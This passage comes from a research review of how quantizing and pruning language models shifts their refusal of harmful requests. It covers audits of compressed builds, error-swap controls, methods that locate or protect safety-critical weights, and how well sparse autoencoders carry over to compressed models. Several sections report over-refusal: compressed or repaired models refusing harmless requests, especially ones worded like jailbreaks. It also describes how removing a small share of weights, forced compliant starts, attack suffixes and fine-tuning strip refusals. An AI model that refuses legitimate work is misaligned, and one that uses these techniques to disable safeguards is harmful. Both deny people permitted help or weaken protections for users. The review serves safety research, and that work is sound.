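| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are in the table, compared with three of the 34 llama.cpp builds. Another two of the 11, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so a quality test would have caught them. The remaining two, both of Qwen2.5-7B, had neither problem.

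Kadadekar also correlated quality measures with safety measures across each model's builds. Each of the 36 pairs of measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. BERTScore and refusal, for example, correlated positively in three models and negatively in the other three. A rule for estimating safety from quality would therefore fail for some models, even if it worked on average.

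The measured refusal rate depends on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar counted them both by matching typical wording and with a judge model, and for one Mistral build the two rates differed by 65 points. A second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 90% of them. The paper reports that none of the ten classifications changed. But by the first judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Q3_K_S build in the table would not reach the 10-point threshold.

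The software may account for part of the difference between formats. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp builds in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in two others. Llama-3.2-1B's quality score apparently rose by 8 points, which rounding alone is unlikely to cause. If the programs formatted the conversation differently, that difference could have both raised the quality score and lowered the refusal rate.

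Rounding the key-value cache can also remove refusals without much effect on quality. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested 11 models with up to 72 billion weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusal collapsed differed by up to four between model families, so the researchers could not recommend one safe setting.

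### Internal signs that did not identify the dangerous builds

If a model's internals showed which builds had lost refusals, developers could skip much of the testing. Kadadekar tried four such measures on the AWQ and GPTQ builds:

- The uncertainty of the first token of the reply did not separate dangerous builds from others.
- The refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's in every build, dangerous or not.
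- Changes in confidence calibration were unrelated to the danger.
- Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of the safer builds.

The wording of the replies was more useful. Dangerous builds tended to lose the original's standard refusal opening and use more varied ones. Kadadekar combined four measures of wording into a score that flagged all ten builds in the table for direct safety testing and rated 23 of the 45 compressed builds as low risk. The best single measure flagged nine of the ten. Kadadekar set the score's weights and thresholds using the same 45 builds, so the score may do worse on new ones.

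### What an 8-bit build changes

One flipped reply is weak evidence that 4-bit rounding has changed a model's safety, because almost any disturbance flips some replies. Kaya measured this background rate by testing 8-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B alongside 4-bit ones. The main 4-bit builds used plain rounding in groups of 64 weights, at 4.5 bits per weight.

In the first test, the *forced start*, Kaya gave each model 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each. The model then either continued the harmful answer or switched to a refusal. A judge model labelled the results.

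| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped, 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Net shift in harmful replies, 8 bits (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Labels flipped, 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Net shift in harmful replies, 4 bits (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

The 8-bit builds predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet up to a tenth of their labels flipped. Flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, and none of the 8-bit net shifts was statistically significant. Kaya always took the most likely token, and rerunning the same original gave identical text, so the flips came from the small changes in the weights. As with multiple-choice answers, a small error can change the outcome when the model gives two options nearly equal probability. Here it can change an early token and, with it, the rest of the reply.

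At 4 bits, replies flipped at nearly the same rate in the two 3-billion-weight models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 52 replies became harmful and 52 stopped being harmful, for no net change. In Qwen2.5-3B, 68 became harmful and 33 stopped, a net shift of 6.2 points ((68 − 33) / 562). Kaya therefore tests whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain.

Random sampling changes the label on a reply about as often as 4-bit rounding does. When Kaya sampled two replies to each request from the same original model, their labels differed for 15.1% of requests with Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% with Llama-3.2-3B. Labels differed between the original and its 4-bit build for 18.1% of requests with Qwen and 19.4% with Llama.

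### Two shifts in opposite directions

The forced start made only Qwen2.5-3B less safe at 4 bits. Its share of harmful replies rose by 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8), from 18.0% to 24.2%.

The size of this shift is less certain than its direction. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build produced each reply, and these labels gave a shift of 19.4 points, with an interval of 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the disagreement between Kaya's labels and the judge's comes from a limit of 128 tokens per reply, which cut off 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B replies. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to comply, whereas the judge usually required the harmful content itself. Tripling the limit on 150 of the requests did not remove the shift. Kaya was the only human labeller.

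In the second test, the *free start*, the models received jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, a fall of 10.3 points. Compliance did not change significantly in its 8-bit build or in either Qwen model. Qwen3-4B had seemed to become 10 points more compliant on an earlier set of 200 prompts, but on the 400 new ones the difference was only 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

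The 4-bit Llama build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5%. Its refusal rate on XSTest's plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. The build did not become better at recognising harmful requests, but it seems to have become more likely to refuse any request worded like a jailbreak, harmful or not.

Changes in refusal did not simply follow the overall loss of quality. Kaya measured how well each build predicted the original model's replies to harmless prompts. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B's predictions worsened the least, but its behaviour in the free start changed the most. For Qwen2.5-3B, predictions worsened more in the MXFP4 build than in the plain 4-bit build, but the MXFP4 build showed no shift under a forced start.

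### Replacing the rounding error with other errors

A model might have a general tendency, so that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would push its refusals in the same direction. Alternatively, the shift might depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors. To separate these explanations, Kaya took the rounding error of every weight and added altered versions of it to the original 16-bit weights. Suppose three weights are rounded to steps of 0.1:

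| Version | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| Rounded | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Mirrored error | 0.38 | −0.14 | 0.56 |
| Half-size error | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.59 |
| Shuffled error | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.60 |

The errors are −0.04, +0.02 and +0.02. Mirroring reverses their signs, and shuffling reassigns them among the weights in the group. Kaya also tried Gaussian errors (random numbers drawn from a bell curve), scaled so that each row of a matrix changed by the same overall amount as under real rounding.

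The table shows the net percentage-point change in harmful or compliant replies for the two cases where 4-bit rounding had an effect. Kaya made three shuffled and three Gaussian versions of each model.

| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
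| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random errors caused average shifts of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. The mirrored errors shifted each model in the opposite direction from the real errors. Neither mirrored result is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the real build's result. Larger errors with the same pattern caused larger shifts. Kaya concludes that the specific rounding error determines the direction of each shift.

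The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama, the shuffled errors averaged −4.8 points, about half the real shift, and the Gaussian errors averaged +2.5. The combined average is near zero because these partly cancel. Three of the six random errors moved Llama by 6 points or more. The real shift is larger than any of these, but six examples give only a rough idea of how far a random error can move the model.

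### Why a likelihood check can miss the change

The half-size error made Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant, a significant change. It raised perplexity on the original model's harmless replies by only about 0.5%, which a developer would probably ignore. No actual quantizer produced this version, but it shows that refusal can change before perplexity, the usual measure of damage, rises noticeably.

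Perplexity also grew much faster than the shift as the error grew:

| Size of error, Llama-3.2-3B | Rise in perplexity | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5% | −5.8 |
| Full | 3.9% | −10.3 |
| Double | 25% | −17.8 |

The Taylor expansion behind Optimal Brain Damage suggests why reducing the rounding error may help a model's predictions more than it helps preserve its compliance rate. Near a minimum, the loss rises roughly with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the damage to about a quarter. The original model is probably close to such a minimum when it predicts its own replies. Its compliance rate has no similar reason to be at a minimum or maximum, so it can shift in proportion to the error, in which case halving the error only halves the shift.

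The same reasoning would explain the other controls. If compliance changes in proportion to the error, reversing the error reverses the shift, and random errors cancel on average. A general tendency towards refusal or compliance would have to come from the squared term, because reversing the error does not change that term's sign. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average of the real and mirrored shifts is (−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3 points, so up to a third of the real shift may be a general tendency.

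### How far this reconciles the audits

Two audits of the same model can reach opposite conclusions and both be right if each build's shift depends on its own rounding errors. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ build of that model showed no significant change, and Kaya's GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. Kadadekar and Kaya used different software to make their builds, so the rounding errors would have differed even though the methods had the same names.

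The audits also used different requests, and Kaya's results show that this alone could make them disagree about the same build. Qwen2.5-3B shifted only when Kaya started the reply for it, and Llama-3.2-3B shifted only when it began the reply itself. When Kaya started replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", neither model shifted significantly.

Other results are harder to explain this way. Even the doubled error moved Llama-3.2-3B by only 17.8 points, far less than the 62 and 68 points that Kadadekar reports for the 1-billion-weight Llama. The smaller model may be more fragile, or differences in software may have contributed. In the study by Al Hakim and colleagues, 13 of the 14 usable builds gave fewer safe replies than their originals in Korean, and 11 did in Arabic. Errors with no preferred direction would produce a more even split, although builds of the same model are not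 fully independent. A general loss of ability in those languages seems a more likely cause.

It is also unclear which feature of the rounding error matters. For Llama-3.2-3B, the errors of the MXFP4 build and the plain 4-bit build are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of only 0.07. Yet both builds lowered compliance, and MXFP4's drop of 16.0 points was larger. Kaya also measured movement along the refusal direction. The 4-bit builds moved as expected, towards compliance in Qwen2.5-3B and towards refusal in Llama-3.2-3B, but so did some builds whose behaviour did not change.

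Q4_K_M did comparatively well in both audits. Kaya found no significant shift in either of the two models tested with it, although 11.5% to 15.8% of labels flipped. Q4_K_M uses 5 bits per weight, but the extra bits don't explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B, because a plainly rounded build of the same size became 4.1 points more harmful under a forced start. Kadadekar found little change in refusal with Q4_K_M but rejected one of the six builds after the full set of safety checks. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction. Where memory doesn't allow it, Kaya recommends comparing each build directly with its original.

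## Finding and protecting the weights behind refusal, 2024 to 2026

Comparing a compressed model with its original shows whether refusals have changed, but only after compression. If refusal depended on a small, known set of weights, a compression method could leave those weights unchanged. Since 2024, several groups have looked for such weights, and others have designed compression methods meant to preserve refusals.

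### A few percent of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two chat models (7 and 13 billion weights) for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. These made up about 3% of the weights. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-chat answered from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

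Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tasks, so the fall in accuracy from 58% to 50% removes about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues separated refusal from general ability more cleanly in a second analysis, which examined directions within each weight matrix instead of single weights. About 2.5% of the directions mattered mainly for refusal. One model kept its 58% accuracy after such directions were removed, but it answered 71% of plain harmful requests. Some of these answers may have been broken text, because any reply without a typical refusal phrase counted as an answer.

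The model also needs weights outside the 3% in order to refuse. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for refusal, including those that also served other tasks, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. A model has to understand a request before it can decline it, and it uses many of the same weights for both. The overlap was larger in the attention layers than in the MLPs.

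Preserving these weights also doesn't guarantee that refusals survive later training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests answered to 94%. When Wei and colleagues kept the 67% of weights most important for refusal frozen during fine-tuning, the share was still 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism.

### Light pruning that raised refusal

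If a few weights support refusal, others may weaken it. Wei and colleagues found that removing the weights least relevant to refusal made Llama-2-7B-chat slightly more resistant to some attacks. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found a similar effect with ordinary Wanda pruning, which does not target safety weights. They pruned only the attention layers of three 7-billion-weight models and tested them on 225 harmful tasks, each inside ten jailbreak prompts.

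Pruning 20% of Llama-2-7B-chat's attention weights, or about 6% of the whole model, raised its refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. At 30%, it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna, another chat model, also improved with pruning up to 20%, while Mistral-7B, the least safe of the three before pruning, hardly changed. At 20% pruning, Llama-2's MMLU score fell only from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its GSM8K score from 19.7% to 18.2%.

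The evidence from other attacks is weaker. On 5,720 jailbreak prompts made from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the original model refused 5,699 and the version pruned by 20% refused 5,706. An automated attack succeeded on 4 of 10 requests against the original and on 5, 4, 0 and 4 against versions pruned by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The zero is weak evidence because it is one low count among four pruned versions, each tested on only ten requests, though Hasan and colleagues treat it as a significant improvement.

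They think that pruning makes the model attend less to the story wrapped around a harmful request. An equally plausible explanation is that pruning made the model more likely to refuse anything written like a jailbreak. Kaya later found this effect in a 4-bit model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the model on harmless requests written in the same style, because knowledge and mathematics benchmarks cannot separate them.

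### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Two studies from 2026 pruned models to make them less harmful. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored each weight by how much removing it would make a harmful answer less likely, then kept any weight that the model also needed to follow ordinary instructions. They removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

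The table shows their harm scores before and after pruning. A score of 0 means a refusal or a harmless reply, and 1 means a complete and specific harmful answer.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play jailbreak | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Prompt containing 256 examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
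| After fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Weights identified using one kind of harmful request also contributed to other kinds of harmful output. For instance, removing the weights identified from malware requests sharply reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, while removing random weights of similar size did not. The pruned models evidently retained the underlying knowledge, since they could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was harmful, and fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer.

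General abilities were mostly unchanged, with the largest loss in following instructions. Orgad and colleagues found that the pruned models refused too often, including when asked some harmless questions about money. These extra refusals don't fully explain the improvement, because when the researchers also prevented the models from refusing, the replies to harmful requests often turned into repetitive nonsense.

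The other study, *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026), removed about 3% of the weights. It adapted Wanda's score to compare how strongly each weight contributes to unsafe and safe replies. It pruned one matrix at a time, recomputing the scores as it went, until it reached the target. This gradual approach matters because removing the same share in one pass cut Mistral-7B's usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10.

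| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, further tuned | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

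The fall in unsafe replies is far too large and consistent to be ordinary variation between builds. But usefulness fell in all of these models, and over-refusal rose sharply in most of them. The harmless requests used to measure over-refusal resembled harmful ones, so the models would refuse harmless requests less often in everyday use. A long safety prompt without pruning eliminated unsafe replies from Mistral-7B, but the model then refused 59.7% of the harmless requests and ran more slowly.

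Si and colleagues call the removed weights "unsafe tickets", after the lottery ticket hypothesis. The connection is loose because the hypothesis is about training and they don't retrain anything.

### Whether rounding erases small updates

People often explain refusals lost to quantization differently from those lost to pruning, because quantization rounds weights instead of deleting them. They argue that safety training changes each weight only slightly and that rounding erases the change. For example, if the rounding step is 0.02 and safety training raised a weight by 0.001, the weight rounds to a different value only if the increase carried it past the midpoint between two rounding levels. The chance of that is 0.001 / 0.02, or 5%. If safety training changed every weight by this amount, about 95% of them would round to the same values as they would have without it.

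However, the 5% of weights that do change move by a full step, which is 20 times the intended update. If twenty weights spread evenly across one step are each raised by 0.001, the changes add up to 0.02 before rounding. After rounding, one weight has moved by 0.02 and the other nineteen have not moved, so the total is the same. Rounding therefore preserves the average update but adds noise.

Whether the noise matters depends on how many weights work together. For one weight, its standard deviation is

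0.02 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0044

or more than four times the update. But noise from independent weights partly cancels, so it grows with the square root of their number, while a coordinated update grows in proportion. The table assumes that every input is 1 and every weight received the same update.

| Weights added together | Intended change in output | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
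| 4,096 | 4.1 | 0.28 |

A model with 7 or 8 billion weights typically adds up 4,096 or more products for each output. Real updates are less uniform than this, so they would survive less clearly. Still, the update as a whole may survive even when most weights return to their old codes.

The best evidence for the erasing argument concerns *unlearning*, or training a finished model to forget particular knowledge. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods that also protect general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and rounding to 4 bits raised this to 83%. With one method, retention on the novels rose from 13% to 89%.

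Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates. Unlearning typically uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for Llama-3-8B's original training, so the weights before and after unlearning round to nearly the same values. At 8 bits, the step in the example would be 16 times smaller, 0.00125, and 80% of the weights would get a different code. Zhang and colleagues propose using a larger learning rate only on the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This helped, but they describe the result as highly sensitive to the settings.

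Identical codes may not fully explain the recovery. Rounding to steps of 0.02 also adds an error of about 0.006 to a typical weight, six times the update in the example. If unlearning only suppressed the knowledge through small, precise weight changes, any disturbance of that size might bring it back. Kaya's control could separate the two explanations by adding shuffled rounding errors to the unlearned model's 16-bit weights. If the knowledge also returned in that test, matching codes could not be the cause.

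The unlearning result also does not apply directly to refusal. In Kaya's tests, Llama-3.2-3B became less compliant after 4-bit rounding, the opposite of what would be expected if rounding generally undid safety training. Safety training may also involve larger or better coordinated updates than unlearning does.

### Protecting refusals during quantization

Tests of a protective method should measure over-refusal as well as refusal. The method's gain should also exceed what a different set of rounding errors could produce by chance, which was up to 7.3 points in Kaya's tests.

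*Q-resafe* repairs a model after quantization. In *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe it as fine-tuning the quantized model on specially prepared data, and note that it works only when the weights alone are rounded and some keep more bits than others. Q-resafe's developers found that safety scores varied widely when attack success rates were high, so repeated measurements are especially important for judging its gains. They released a modified benchmark to reduce this variation. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le (2026) proposes instead projecting a quantized model's parameters back into a subspace associated with safety training.

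Alignment-Aware Quantization (AAQ), the method of Wee and colleagues, acts before the rounding. It leaves the model's weights fixed and learns scalings and rotations, as SpinQuant learns rotations, but with a different goal. It pulls the build's predictions towards those of the chat model and pushes them away from those of the pretrained model, which has had no safety training:

loss = KL(chat ‖ build) − 0.75 × KL(pretrained ‖ build)

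The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and pretrained models differ most. Calibration uses 128 passages of Wikipedia text, so it doesn't require collecting harmful requests.

Subtracting the second term can reward a build for refusing more often than the chat model does. Suppose the chat model begins a reply with "Sorry" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20%, while the pretrained model does so 30% and 70% of the time. A build that matches the chat model exactly has a loss of −0.44, but one that says "Sorry" 90% of the time has a lower, and therefore better, loss of −0.73. The method adjusts only a few parameters, which limits how far a build can move in this direction.

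The table compares the SafetyBench accuracy of AAQ with that of OSTQuant, the method AAQ builds on. Both methods round weights and activations to 4 bits.

| Model | Pretrained | Chat model, 16-bit | Plain 4-bit | OSTQuant | AAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 35.9 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.1 | 59.8 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

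Wee and colleagues say that quantized models revert to their state before safety training. The plain 4-bit builds don't fit that description, because they scored well below the pretrained models. These builds also lost nearly all their general ability, so they probably could no longer answer the questions.

AAQ's gains over OSTQuant, between 0.7 and 2.6 points, are well within the differences in accuracy that SpinQuant's developers saw between random rotations. More importantly, Kharinaev and colleagues' results for an abliterated model show that SafetyBench can miss a loss of refusals. The AAQ results are therefore weak evidence of whether the quantized models refuse harmful requests, and none of the reported measures (perplexity, general accuracy and SafetyBench) tests for over-refusal.

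Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to restore refusals that a model lost earlier, during fine-tuning. In a chat model, harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations in the middle and later layers. Fine-tuning blurs this difference, especially if the training data contain some harmful examples. Q-realign works in three steps:

1. For each layer of the original chat model, train a simple linear classifier that gives harmful activations a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.
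2. While quantizing the fine-tuned model, adjust the scaling and clipping so that harmless requests produce nearly the same outputs as before.
3. For harmful requests, adjust the same settings to raise the classifier's score s, by reducing the loss ln(1 + e^(−s)).

An activation that has drifted to the harmless side and has a score of −1 has a loss of 1.31. Raising its score to 2 lowers the loss to 0.13.

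Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on instruction data in which 0% to 20% of the examples were harmful. Across these settings, the harmful score averaged 37.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.6% after Q-realign, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. The best competing method reached a harmful score of 12.7%. With 20% harmful examples, Q-realign lowered the score from 51.0% to 11.0%.

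Each figure is the average of three runs. The gain is much larger than any shift Kaya saw from rounding alone, and 8-bit rounding barely moved the rates in Kaya's models, so it is unlikely to have caused the gain. But neither the harmful score nor MMLU would show a rise in over-refusal. Q-realign is designed to push activations towards the region where the model refuses, so harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are an obvious test case.

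### Protecting refusals during pruning

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) also relies on the difference between harmful and harmless activations. Its method builds on *probe pruning*, which chooses what to remove while the model is running. It first runs a small part of the input through a few layers, then uses the result to choose channels for the full computation. This saves computation but may leave out channels that the model needs for refusal.

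The new method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning (AAPP), compares the probe's activations with stored averages for harmful and harmless prompts. If the activations are closer to the harmful average, AAPP reserves places for the channels most active on harmful prompts and fills the remaining places by the usual score. For example, in a layer with ten channels and 30% pruning, seven channels stay, including three from the reserved group. Patel and colleagues assume that these reserved channels help the model refuse. Some may instead help it answer, like the weights that Orgad and colleagues removed.

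At 30% pruning, all three models tested refused more jailbreak prompts when pruned with AAPP than with ordinary probe pruning. In the model with the largest gain, the refusal rate was 57% with AAPP and 38% with ordinary probe pruning. The smallest relative gain was 13%, for Gemma-3-12B.

Unlike the quantization studies, this study also indirectly reports how the model treated harmless prompts. Patel and colleagues treat the unpruned model's decisions as correct, so the flip rate, the share of decisions that changed after pruning, is one minus the accuracy.

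| Model, 30% pruned | Method | Decisions flipped | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Probe pruning | 37.6% | 31.3% |
| | AAPP | 25.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Probe pruning | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| | AAPP | 14.2% | 9.2% |

AAPP reduced both rates, so it did not simply make the models refuse everything. If "false acceptance rate" has its usual meaning, the share of harmful prompts that the model wrongly answered, then the Llama build must also have wrongly refused at least 25.9% of the harmless ones, or the overall flip rate would be lower. These figures are approximate because the paper's text and table disagree on some of them.

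A simpler protection is to include harmful requests and refusals in the pruning method's calibration text. Without them, Wanda will tend to give low importance scores to weights that serve only refusal. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, pruned two chat models by 50% with Wanda, calibrating once on ordinary instructions and once on harmful requests with refusals. The last column shows whether the refusal direction was still clearest at the same layer and token position as in the original model.

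| Model | Build | Attack success, plain requests | With attack suffix | Direction's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 16% | 9% | – |
| | Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% | Moved |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% | Moved |
| | Magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | Moved |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 1% | 1% | – |
| | Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% | Moved |
| | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% | Same |

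An attack suffix is a string of text, found by a search program, that makes a model more likely to comply. Calibrating on refusals reduced the damage from these attacks in both models. The test used only 100 requests and one build per setting, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

A single direction still controlled refusal in every pruned or quantized model tested. Its position changed in most of the pruned models but in none of those quantized with LLM.int8() or AWQ. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that a change in position is associated with lower safety, and that this helps explain why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

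Their own figures don't support this well. The Llama-3 build whose direction stayed in place lost more safety than the one whose direction moved. In Llama-2, the direction moved in the build calibrated on refusals, but that build was almost as safe as the original. Kadadekar also found quantized builds that had lost most of their refusals even though the direction had barely changed.

Chhabra and Khalili also propose a repair, Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD), which uses the refusal direction to make a compressed model refuse more reliably. They report better safety, measured by attack success, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy on five benchmarks. They did not test for over-refusal, a serious omission because adding the refusal direction also made these compressed models refuse harmless requests.

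## Whether interpretability findings hold for the compressed model, 2025 to 2026

Finding a refusal direction takes only a few dozen prompts, so researchers can repeat the search for each version of a model. Other interpretability tools take far more work to make, and developers usually make them for the original model, so those who release a compressed copy need to know whether the tools still work on it. LIME and SHAP, which explain individual answers, became less reliable when Tropeano and colleagues removed attention layers. Most of the other evidence concerns *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), small networks that represent a model's activations using a few active features, many of which people can label with a meaning.

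### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The *superposition hypothesis* is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share them. A feature can be anything the model keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. An SAE tries to separate the features again. It takes the activation vector x from one place in the model, usually the residual stream after a particular layer, and computes

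h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector h has one entry per feature and is much longer than x. For Gemma-2-2B, x has 2,304 entries and a standard SAE has 16,384 features. The *reconstruction* x̂ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activity. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards keeping most features at zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They can also switch a feature off and see how the model's behaviour changes.

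A sparse autoencoder is trained on the original model's activations, and compression shifts those activations, which can turn off a weakly active feature. Suppose a feature has encoder weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −1. If the original model's activation is (0.9, 0.8), the feature is active, with a value of 0.54 + 0.64 − 1 = 0.18. If the compressed model's activation is (0.8, 0.6), the value is 0.48 + 0.48 − 1 = −0.04, which ReLU sets to zero. The same shift would have little effect on a strongly active feature. If the original activation were (3, 4), the value would fall only from 4 to 3.78.

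When an SAE feature stops activating in the compressed model, the model may have lost the concept, or it may still use the concept in a slightly different form that the SAE no longer detects. The SAE's output alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Methods that rotate the residual stream, such as QuaRot and SliceGPT, would make every feature unreadable unless the researcher first rotated the activations back.

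### Early evidence that old SAEs still work

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed 50% of the weights of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda. They then compared each original model's SAE, a pruned version of that SAE, and a new SAE trained on the pruned model. The table shows results for the residual stream after layer 12 of the pruned Gemma-2-2B. The last column gives the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. The loss without any SAE was 3.125.

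| SAE | Variance explained | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original's | 86.7% | 3.234 |
| Original's, 25% pruned | 86.7% | 3.219 |
| Original's, 50% pruned | 82.8% | 3.297 |
| Newly trained | 88.3% | 3.297 |

The new SAE explained slightly more variance, but its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions slightly less well, so training it brought little benefit. This comparison doesn't show how much pruning worsened the SAEs' performance, because Gupte and colleagues tested them only on the pruned model.

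Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, made the missing comparison for two Gemma models with publicly released SAEs. They measured the share of activation variance that the SAE reconstruction does not explain.

| Model | Build | Variance unexplained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Original | 1.1% | 64.2 |
| | Wanda, 30% zeros | 1.6% | 822 |
| | Wanda, 50% zeros | 2.4% | 34,020 |
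| | Magnitude, 50% zeros | 7.7% | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 26.7% | 410 |
| | Wanda, 30% zeros | 28.3% | 489 |
| | Wanda, 50% zeros | 37.3% | 904 |
| | Magnitude, 50% zeros | 53.3% | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using their SAEs, at least at moderate levels of pruning. The best result in the table is a poor basis for this advice, because the SAE for Gemma 3 1B still explained 97.6% of the variance when the model had a perplexity of 34,020 and could hardly predict text. Good reconstruction evidently doesn't mean that the model still works as it did. One possible reason is that a few very large channels account for most of the variance in this model. Before pruning, its SAE explained almost all of the variance with only about 11 active features per token, whereas the Gemma 2 SAE used about 89 and explained much less.

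### When reconstruction holds up but interventions fail

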